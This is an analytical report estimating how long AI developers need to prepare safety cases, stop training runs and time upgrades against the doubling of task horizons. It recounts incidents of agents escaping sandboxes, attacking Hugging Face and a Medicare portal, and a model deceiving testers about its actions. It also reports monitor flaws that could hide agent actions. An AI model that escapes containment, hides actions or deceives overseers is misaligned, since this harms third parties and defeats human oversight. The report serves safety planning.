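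| Forecaster | System | Standard | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues | Frontier models of 2024 | A rudimentary case | Already feasible |
| Clymer | Current models that might help with weapons | High assurance | Already feasible |
| Clymer | Superintelligence | Over 90%, perhaps over 95%, confidence | Possible with a couple of years of careful research |
| Clymer | Dramatically superhuman AI | High assurance | Not for at least five years |
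| Greenblatt | AI that dominates top human experts, built within four years | Example limit of 0.25% existential risk | Less than a 20% chance |

Clymer and Greenblatt disagree much less than they appear to, and both could be right. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that a system is safe still allows a 10 per cent chance that it isn't, which is 40 times Greenblatt's example limit.

Greenblatt and Clymer seem to differ about how much earlier AI systems can speed up the work. Greenblatt estimates, on assumptions he calls optimistic, that AI help might add the equivalent of six years of research before the dangerous system arrives. But five of those years would come from systems capable enough to need a strong safety case themselves. Clymer's chain depends on solving this problem at each link.

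Greenblatt's 20 per cent is the chance of success by a certain date, so it is not a lead time either. It partly reflects how much disruption a company would accept. He thinks a company that stopped until it had a high-assurance case would have to stop for many years, and that no AI company is likely to do so alone.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

Developers already publish much of the material needed for a safety case. System cards contain capability tests and descriptions of safeguards, but they do not generally explain why the results show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report came closer, because its argument linked a specific danger, the misuse of a model to make biological weapons, to specific defences and the tests of those defences.

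When Anthropic published sketches of possible safety case arguments in 2024, it said that a complete version "could easily be hundreds of pages long". Staff can write several hundred pages in a few weeks if they already have the results. Templates would save some of that time. Keeping records from the start of development would also help, because a team that has to reconstruct old test conditions may need to repeat the tests.

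On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

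According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also require the training team to explain how it will align, contain and monitor the model before a run is approved. Another employee then writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps and separately estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that might invalidate the case, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

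These steps add several handovers, so even an uncontroversial case will probably take weeks. A serious objection from the dissenter, or a veto, could send the team back to testing for months.

By November 18, 51 days after publishing the proposal, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing model releases. A large developer can therefore introduce the procedure quickly, although OpenAI was already using parts of it in September. The 51 days don't measure how long it takes to assemble a convincing case, and OpenAI hasn't said how much its releases have slowed.

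The guidelines also set a lower standard than Greenblatt's. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers them a great improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that the method relies on listing known risks. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This matters for the argument from trust because a hundred blocked escapes would be good reason to distrust the model, even if they showed that the safeguards worked.

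Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in a proposal that InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on December 1. They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor what models do, which OpenAI says becomes harder as capabilities grow. If monitoring does become harder, each new safety case could take longer to assemble than the one before.

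### Whether a risk report is a better goal

Some specialists in older safety-critical industries think AI researchers have misunderstood safety cases, a method they borrowed from those industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026), a University of York paper, objects that most safety cases proposed for frontier AI argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, the paper says, a system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests, such as those of an engine against bird strikes, are one part of the argument for its safety.

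One view is that a safety case should begin with the first design decisions and continue until the developer retires the system. For instance, a developer might change a model's training to limit what it learns about weapons. A team that starts writing the safety case after training can report that this wasn't done, but fixing it could mean training the model again. On this view, the lead time begins before training, although a developer that works this way should have much less left to do at the end.

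OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the criticism, because they require an argument before a run continues. But Feakins and colleagues also oppose making a separate case for each stage of development, since decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. A case that covers only reinforcement learning could miss dangers from the earlier training data or from how customers later use the model.

Greenblatt and Clymer question whether safety cases are the right goal for now. Both prefer risk reports, in which a company describes the dangers it has found without having to conclude that the model is safe. Clymer points out that these take less work and restrict development less, which makes them politically easier. Greenblatt expects companies to go ahead even when they can't make a strong case. He also worries that asking researchers to argue for a model's safety will bias their thinking, and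 that some will spend their time on tests whose failure wouldn't change anyone's decision.

Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes bad safety cases, known in the field as "paper safety". They think a good one collects evidence of risk throughout development. They are probably right about good practice in industries with experienced reviewers and regulators who can refuse a licence. But frontier developers mostly review their own cases under commercial pressure, so Greenblatt's worry about bias seems justified for them.

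A risk report is also easier to schedule than a safety case, because a company can finish one by a fixed date even if it concludes that the danger is high or unknown. The company can finish a safety case only if the evidence supports the claim, and it may never get that evidence. A risk report is therefore more realistic for a company with a model due in three months. But the report does little to limit the danger unless the company has decided in advance what result would stop the release.

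### How soon a case goes out of date

A safety case may go out of date very quickly. Buhl and colleagues suggest updating one at regular intervals or after events such as a new jailbreak or a major improvement in the tools around a model. They mention two years as a possible period of validity, but recent models have followed one another much faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra in internal testing for release less than a month after GPT-6 Astra.

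Suppose a developer needs eight weeks to gather evidence for a safety case, two to answer objections and four for outside review, or 14 weeks in total. If a new model is ready every ten weeks, the developer has to delay some models, cut the review short, or employ enough staff to prepare two cases at once. If it could reuse two-thirds of the work, an update would take a little under five weeks, which would fit a ten-week cycle but not a monthly one.

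How much of an earlier safety case a developer can reuse depends on the argument. Evidence about a sandbox or a procedure for handling alerts may still apply to the next model, provided that the new model isn't much better at breaking out. Capability tests need repeating because a new model is meant to be more capable. Evidence of trustworthiness may be the least reusable, because a new model can behave worse than its predecessor. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued with a task without asking the user for permission.

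OpenAI cancelled the release and hoped to use the same base model for further training. Each new version will need its own alignment tests, even though much of the underlying model is unchanged. A developer can save time by preparing the tests and booking the reviewers before each version is ready, but it can't complete the evidence until it has tested that version.

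## How long it takes to stop a training run or withdraw a model

A developer that can't finish its security, safeguards or safety case in time can still stop training or withdraw the model. Engineers can halt a training run in minutes and replace a hosted model within about a day. Noticing a problem and resuming work afterwards can take longer. In the cases from 2025 and 2026, developers took from less than a day to about three months to notice a problem, and most of the work they stopped was on hold for between 11 days and about six weeks.

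### Why stopping is quick and holding is expensive

A developer usually detects a problem, finds its cause and decides what to do before it stops a training run or withdraws a model. It then pauses the work while staff make repairs, and resumes when they finish. A cautious company stops before it knows the cause. It loses some computing time but prevents further harm during the investigation.

The stop itself is quick because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training. They do this anyway because chips fail during long runs. A checkpoint contains the weights and whatever else the training software needs to resume, such as its place in the training data. Engineers pause a run by ending its jobs and resume it by loading the latest checkpoint, so they lose only the work done since the last save.

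Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each and saves a checkpoint every hour. An abrupt stop loses at most an hour of work, which is 10,000 chip-hours, or $20,000. Leaving the chips idle for two weeks wastes 3.36 million chip-hours, or about $6.7 million. A manager who hesitates to stop the run is therefore probably worried about how long the hold will last.

### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

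OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives dates for most of the company's decisions before and after the July 2026 attack. The later entries come from OpenAI's posts of August 18 and September 1.

| Date in 2026 | Event or decision | Days from start of attack |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team noticed that an agent had forbidden internet access | −46 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop | −14 |
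| July 5 | OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline | −6 |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations | −4 |
| July 11–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible | 5 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool raised another alert | 8 |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and stopped the evaluation | 9 |
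| July 23 | Staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research models involved | 12 |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives | 14 |
| July 29 | Staff found and shut down one more checkpoint | 18 |
| August 18 | OpenAI announced a two-week training pause, with its largest run still on hold | 38 |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarted the largest run | 48 |
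| September 1 | OpenAI was still holding back some smaller runs | 52 |

OpenAI stopped the evaluation nine days after the attack began, and detection took eight of those days. But the company had its first clear chance to stop the evaluation on June 27, 23 days before it did. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Slow detection and expense don't explain the decision, because responders had already traced the alert to the right evaluation and halting it would have cost very little.

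The halt in early July was quick, but OpenAI restarted its evaluations before it understood the problem. It did so two days after disabling the compromised service, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. Those two days therefore shouldn't be counted as the recovery time.

OpenAI's stop on July 20 also came a week after the attack had ended. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the attack without OpenAI's help, two days after noticing it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers.

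Stopping every copy of the model took nine more days. A training run is one set of jobs, but researchers can copy a checkpoint into many experiments and train other models from it. Staff thought they had shut everything down by July 23, but found another active checkpoint on July 29. OpenAI moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. A developer that already tracks every copy, as RAND's SL3 benchmark requires, should be able to stop them all much faster.

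OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, but does not say when it began. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training on July 20. If the pause began that day, it ended on August 3. It can't have begun later than August 4, because on August 18 OpenAI described it as finished.

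OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The hold lasted 39 days if it began on July 20, but only the last ten, from August 18 to August 28, are certain. In mid-August, a "significant number" of other jobs involving Astra were also still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which seems sensible because it needed the results to decide what else could restart.

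Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from July 7 to 13. Their review therefore does not cover the June decision to continue or the decisions to stop and resume.

### OpenAI's pause in September

On September 20, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. By September 25, OpenAI had announced a wider pause covering the training of its most capable models.

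The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. That count starts on September 20, the day of the incident. If some of the work stopped only when OpenAI announced the wider pause, that part may have been on hold for as little as six days.

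Outsiders did not learn that training had resumed until 22 days later, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on October 23. Until then, anyone using public announcements to measure the pause would have counted those days as part of it.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before it restarted training. After the July attack, the company had cut most of the connections through which models might reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining services. Many of these weaknesses were presumably still present when OpenAI restarted its largest run in August, despite its repairs over the summer.

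OpenAI said the tests found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, but outside confirmation was limited. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research described several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

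Training also resumed under tighter rules. OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without live internet access until it had better safeguards, and still described this as its approach on November 18, 59 days after the incident. The 11 days are therefore the time it took to restart training in a more restricted form. A research project that needed the live internet had to wait longer or change its methods.

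### Anthropic and the Medicare portal

Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions, in incidents dating back to April 2026. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on July 23, at least 84 days after the earliest incidents and two days after OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's statement may have prompted Anthropic to look more closely at its own tests.

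The company also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and reassigned about 150 engineers. If the engineers spent four weeks on the new work, that would be about 600 engineer-weeks. Small developers could not reassign that many people at once, so a similar repair might take them months.

Detection can take even longer when an agent acts on someone else's website. In June 2026, an AI agent accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The company behind the agent learned of this in August and reported it in September. Depending on the exact dates, discovery took between 32 and 91 days, and reporting took up to 60 more.

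An agent may finish its task within hours, so a company that discovers unauthorised activity two months later has nothing left to stop. It can only investigate, tell the people affected and change the conditions for future agents. This seems to be common. By late October, OpenAI's review of past activity had led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

### What delays the decision

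Some costs of a pause are easy to estimate. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A developer can still use its chips during a pause. OpenAI continued with smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products, and Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety.

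The cost of delaying the next model is harder to estimate. A company may have promised that model to customers or investors, and rivals keep training theirs in the meantime. The decision is easiest when it concerns one internal evaluation, as in June, and much harder when the company would have to stop the training run for its next flagship model.

Stopping is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability that the alert reflects a serious problem. If a pause costs $5 million and would prevent $500 million of harm, the company should stop when that probability is above 1 per cent. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, stopping is in its own interest only above 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, a manager thinking only about the company would continue, even though the expected harm to everyone affected exceeds the cost of stopping.

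OpenAI has since changed its rules for the most serious alerts. The safety, security and research teams are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The target for raising the alert is also 30 minutes, so the whole process should take about an hour. If this rule had applied to the June 27 alert, the evaluation would probably have stopped 23 days earlier, because the suspicious activity was real.

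The rule is practical only if false alarms are rare. If a run stops for four hours once a week because staff can't clear an alert, it loses 2.4 per cent of its time. With 20 such stops a week, it would lose nearly half, and managers would soon want to relax the rule. OpenAI is also working on tools that would end an evaluation automatically when nobody responds, which matters most at night and on holidays.

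OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, with large differences between kinds of work. A ten-week job that spends all its computing power running a model would take about twelve weeks with this monitoring on the same chips. A company deciding whether to stop should take into account that the conditions for resuming can continue to slow its work after the pause.

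### Withdrawing a released model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it by sending users' requests to another model. OpenAI did this in April 2025 because an update had made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI released the update on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28. The restoration took about 24 hours.

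The GPT-4o rollback was close to the easiest possible case. The previous version was ready and had served the same users a few days earlier, and nobody needed to rebuild a product to use it. The fault was also visible in ordinary conversations, so a very large number of people encountered it at once. Detection would probably take much longer if the problem were a rare dangerous ability that only a few users knew how to exploit and had strong reasons to keep secret.

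Withdrawing a whole model is more disruptive than reversing an update. A business may have tested its software with that model for months, and the nearest substitute may give different answers or lack a feature. Customers had to manage without Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for roughly 18 days when it was suspended in 2026. The length of the suspension is little evidence of how fast anyone could switch the model off.

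A developer can avoid most of this disruption by holding the model back before release. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI lost some expected sales and time, but no outside customer depended on the new model, and GPT-6 Astra was already available. OpenAI later cited this as an example of holding models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

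None of these methods works for open weights, which anyone can download and run. The developer can remove the download page but, as with stolen weights, it has no control over existing copies. It can release a safer successor, but people who want the dangerous abilities can keep using the old model. So any testing that might change the developer's mind has to happen before release.

### Stopping times compared

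| Case | Event to detection | Detection to stop | Stop to resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | 8 days from the start of the attack | 1 day for the evaluation, 10 days for the last known checkpoint | Two weeks for deployment-focused training; 10 to 39 days for the largest run |
| OpenAI, counting from the June 27 alert | Already detected | 23 days | As above |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Less than a day, by OpenAI's count | Less than a day for the affected run, up to 5 days for other work | 6 to 11 days, without internet access |
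| Anthropic, incidents from April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; at least 84 days from the earliest incidents to the halt | Several weeks for higher-risk training environments |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | 32 to 91 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | About 2 days | About 1 day to begin, then 24 hours | Previous version restored immediately |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | About 18 days |
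| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Found in tests before release | Unknown | Release cancelled |

Detection time varied the most, from less than a day to around three months. A company that wants to stop sooner will therefore usually gain more from better monitoring than from a faster shutdown process. The Hugging Face case is a partial exception because OpenAI had a useful alert in June but did not act on it.

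OpenAI handled the September incident much faster than the July one. Its new monitoring probably helped, and managers had just seen the consequences of waiting. The September incident was also smaller, so it is hard to tell how much the company had improved.

These cases also underrepresent slow detection, because they exclude incidents that developers haven't found yet. Estimates based on them should allow for delays longer than any in the table.

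### Whether developers have bound themselves to stop

Developers have made several promises to stop under certain conditions, but they have usually kept the right to decide when those conditions apply. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Because each company sets its own limits, it can keep this promise by setting them high. In its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), OpenAI said it remained committed to its summit promises.

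OpenAI's more specific *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" capabilities until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards are necessary. OpenAI's management can approve or reject the recommendations without needing outside approval, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

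The framework can also change while the company is applying it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting it while the largest training run was still on hold. OpenAI said the new version would be broader, covering training as well as deployment. But because OpenAI can rewrite the framework during an emergency, it is weak evidence of what the company will do in the next one.

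Anthropic's early pledge to pause went further than most, but the company dropped it in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. This argument is strongest for long pauses. A company with a three-month lead that stops for 11 days is still about 80 days ahead. If it stops for a year, its rivals will be about nine months ahead, and it may have little influence over how the most capable models behave.

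The argument hardly applies to the pauses of 2026, because they were so short. OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important training without a public agreement that its rivals would do the same, and it remained a leading developer. Anthropic paused some of its own training environments six months after dropping its pledge. A pledge limited to several weeks would therefore have harmed Anthropic much less than its old one might have, though it would not help with a problem that took a year to solve.

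The two OpenAI pauses also followed incidents, but the separate hold on Astra shows that a test result can trigger a partial stop. Axios suggested that the hold could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns. What managers did in these cases is probably a better guide to when a developer will stop than the wording of its policy.

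### What developers can prepare

*Deployment corrections* (2023) is a guide to what developers should do if a released model turns out to be dangerous, based partly on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. The responses it describes include blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a feature, prohibiting certain uses and shutting the model down. Having several options makes it easier to respond early, because staff can reduce the danger without first persuading senior managers to withdraw a profitable product.

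The guide recommends that developers control access to their models, which rules out releasing the weights openly. It also recommends that they maintain a dedicated team with a response plan, and tell business customers in advance that they may restrict or withdraw a model. Terms like these give customers a reason to keep a substitute ready. Without them, a customer may threaten to sue or leave while the developer is deciding whether to act.

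After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made plans to apply similar ideas to models still in development. It is building tools that can halt every evaluation of a certain type, or every job that uses a certain agent, without responders having to find the jobs one by one. It is also defining who can pause work, who can approve restarting it, and which kinds of behaviour staff must report to senior colleagues. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes procedures for detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents.

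A developer can measure some of these times before an emergency. It could plant a harmless copy of a model in an unexpected part of its systems, ask the response team to stop every copy, and time them. If the team missed the planted copy, the developer would learn that its records were poor without going through a real incident. OpenAI was nine days into one when it found its last active checkpoint. Restarting from a checkpoint in a restricted environment is also worth practising, because managers may be quicker to stop a run if they have recently seen one resume without damage.

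## Comparing the lead times with the doubling of task horizons

If the best task horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about a quarter during a six-week upgrade, nearly triples during a six-month one and grows 512-fold during a three-year one. A developer can therefore begin a six-week upgrade when its models are already close to being dangerous, but has to begin a three-year one while they are still far too weak to need it.

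### How fast horizons have doubled

METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure and found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

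METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January using 228 tasks instead of 170, and found three different doubling times depending on the year the trend started. Poleg, who charts METR's results file, gives almost the same doubling time as METR for the years since 2023, using data up to April 2026. METR changed its tasks again in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that horizons were then doubling about every 3.6 months.

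| Period covered | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, calculated in January 2026 | 196 days | METR |
| Since 2023, calculated in January 2026 | 131 days (range 107 to 161) | METR |
| Since 2024, calculated in January 2026 | 89 days | METR |
| Since 2023, with data to April 2026 | About 129 days | Poleg |
| Recent models, November 2026 | About 3.6 months, or 110 days | Faisal |

Four months, or about 122 days, is a reasonable doubling time to plan around. It lies within METR's range for the trend since 2023, and MIT Technology Review gave the same figure for METR's chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 89-day figure comes from fewer models, and METR published no range for it. The 196-day figure gives much weight to the years before 2023, when progress was slower.

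Ajeya Cotra underestimated progress in 2026 by relying on the slowest figure. On January 14, she forecast the longest task horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She set her median higher, at 24 hours, and her 80th percentile at 40. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours. By November, the longest reported horizon was already about 40 hours, or one working week.

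### Where the measurements run out

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's range for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". It is also least certain how long the longest tasks take people. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January set that would take a person at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest.

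In May 2026, METR warned on its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Anyone who had planned to start an upgrade when time horizons reached 20 or 60 hours could no longer rely on the tracker to determine when that had happened.

The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people much longer. The working-week figure comes from press accounts of this update, which name OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that reached it. The figure fits the earlier trend well. A best horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every four months, would have reached 40 hours in early September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra. But the February range was so wide that many other rates would have fitted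 too, and Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for people who failed a task and for times based on only a few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon rises by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. Models would then reach any given horizon log₂ 2.3, or 1.2, doublings earlier, which is nearly five months at the four-month rate.

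### Turning a lead time into a starting point

During an upgrade with lead time *L*, the best horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*), where *D* is the doubling time. If the upgrade has to be ready when the horizon reaches a threshold *H*, work must start when the horizon is *h*:

*h* = *H* ÷ 2^(*L*/*D*)

The table shows the growth factor, 2^(*L*/*D*), for three lead times: approximately the longest plausible length of OpenAI's monitoring repair, the SL5 task force's target for activation, and a rough figure for building SL5 from scratch.

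| Lead time | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Six months | 4.1 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| Three years | About 5,000 times | 512 times | 48 times |

The choice of doubling time matters more the longer an upgrade takes. It hardly affects the estimated growth in task horizons during a six-week upgrade, but over a three-year upgrade the fastest rate gives about a hundred times as much growth as the slowest.

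An error in the threshold is easier to deal with. Halving *H* also halves *h*, so the start comes one doubling time earlier, whatever the lead time.

### An example with tasks of one working month

Suppose a developer wants its protection ready when models can complete tasks that take a person one working month, or 167 hours. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that point, and a developer might have good reasons to choose a much lower or higher threshold.

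| Lead time | Start at, if doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 120 hours | 131 hours | 144 hours |
| Six months | 40 hours | 59 hours | 88 hours |
| Three years | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 3.5 hours |

If task horizons double every four months, a three-year upgrade had to start when the best horizon was about 20 minutes. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, so the best horizon passed that point before 2025.

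Counting back from the projected date gives an even earlier start. Models had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and need 3.8 more doublings to reach 167 hours. At four months per doubling, that takes about 15 months, until around May 2027. A developer that needs three years to prepare would have had to start in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. That model's horizon was about 6 minutes rather than 20, because horizons then doubled faster than every four months. A developer that waited for a 20-minute horizon would have started up to seven months late.

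A horizon of 20 minutes is also a poor alarm because a small improvement could carry a model straight past it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

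That flat stretch might also have made the trend since 2024 look too steep, because it included the leading models of early 2024. But growth stayed fast after the leading models had moved past it. The best horizon rose from about one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later, doubling about every three and a half months.

For a six-month activation, the starting point is 59 hours, which the trend reached in about mid-November 2026. Because 59 hours is more than three times the limit of METR's January tasks, a developer following this rule would have had to use the new tasks, its own tests or the calendar to decide when to start.

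The SL5 task force aims for 2028 or 2029, after the trend in task horizons reaches a working month. On the same trend, the longest task horizon would be nearly four times that threshold at the start of 2028 and almost 30 times it at the end of that year. SL5 could also be needed early according to the task force's own sources. Thiergart and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, who said that AI may be only one to two years from building its successor autonomously, and OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028.

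### The delay before outsiders see a measurement

METR's trend uses the release dates of public models, but a developer has the weights long before release. When METR reported on its 11-week investigation of Anthropic on November 5, 2026, the company had three unreleased models. The oldest had finished training in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It had therefore gone unreleased for more than three months.

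Measuring the model adds time. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because runs fail and several people have to check whether the model cheated. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared on METR's tracker 15 days after its release, and Claude Opus 4.5 after 25. But in mid-August 2026, the tracker still had no horizon for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

If the whole delay is three and a half months, the best internal horizon is about 1.8 times the published one at the four-month rate. When the published figure is 40 hours, a developer may already have a model at about 73 hours. The delay, *M*, simply adds to the lead time for anyone who relies on published figures:

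published *h* = *H* ÷ 2^((*L* + *M*)/*D*)

A six-month activation must then begin when the published horizon is about 32 hours rather than 59. The trend passed 32 hours in late July 2026. A developer can avoid most of this delay by testing its own models during training, but each full measurement still takes a week or two.

### Upgrades that wait for one another

The lead times for different upgrades often have to be added together. A developer needs strong security before training produces weights worth stealing, and it can't finish its safety case until it has tested the safeguards the case relies on.

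The schedule below counts back from the mid-May 2027 release of a model with a 167-hour horizon. It uses the hypothetical 14-week safety case from earlier and allows 12 weeks for safeguards, about as long as Anthropic took to activate its first classifiers. The 12 weeks for the training run and 30 months for SL5 preparation are invented. The horizons are for the best released model, assuming they double every four months.

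| Work | Time needed | Latest start | Horizon at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | 14 weeks | Early February 2027 | 96 hours |
| Safeguards | 12 weeks | Mid-November 2026 | 59 hours |
| Training run | 12 weeks | Mid-November 2026 | 59 hours |
| SL5 activation | Six months | Mid-May 2026 | 21 hours |
| SL5 building, chips and vetting | 30 months | Mid-November 2023 | 7 minutes |

The developer can build the safeguards during the training run, so those 12 weeks count only once. SL5 activation has to finish before the run starts, or the new weights would be exposed. The developer therefore has to start activation at least a year before release, and the latest start for the whole SL5 upgrade moves from May 2024 to November 2023.

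A planner who scheduled safeguards and the safety case in parallel would start both at a task horizon of 96 hours, when the safeguards should already be working, and would lose 12 weeks. If the safeguards needed a new design that took six months, instead of an update, work on them would have to start in early August 2026.

Anthropic's own plans include a dependency of this kind. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026 the company said it had not reached the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's best estimate for October was that Anthropic was improving its models about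 twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

METR's access began on August 12, and its report came out 85 days later. If the threshold was crossed during the investigation, a six-month upgrade started when the report came out would have finished the following May. A company can use an outside finding like this to check its plans, but it needs an earlier trigger to start the work.

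### The same example with ranges

The mid-May date depends on single values for two uncertain quantities. This table shows when the best released model would reach 167 hours, recalculated using the low and high ends of METR's February range for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra gives as 5.3 and 66 hours.

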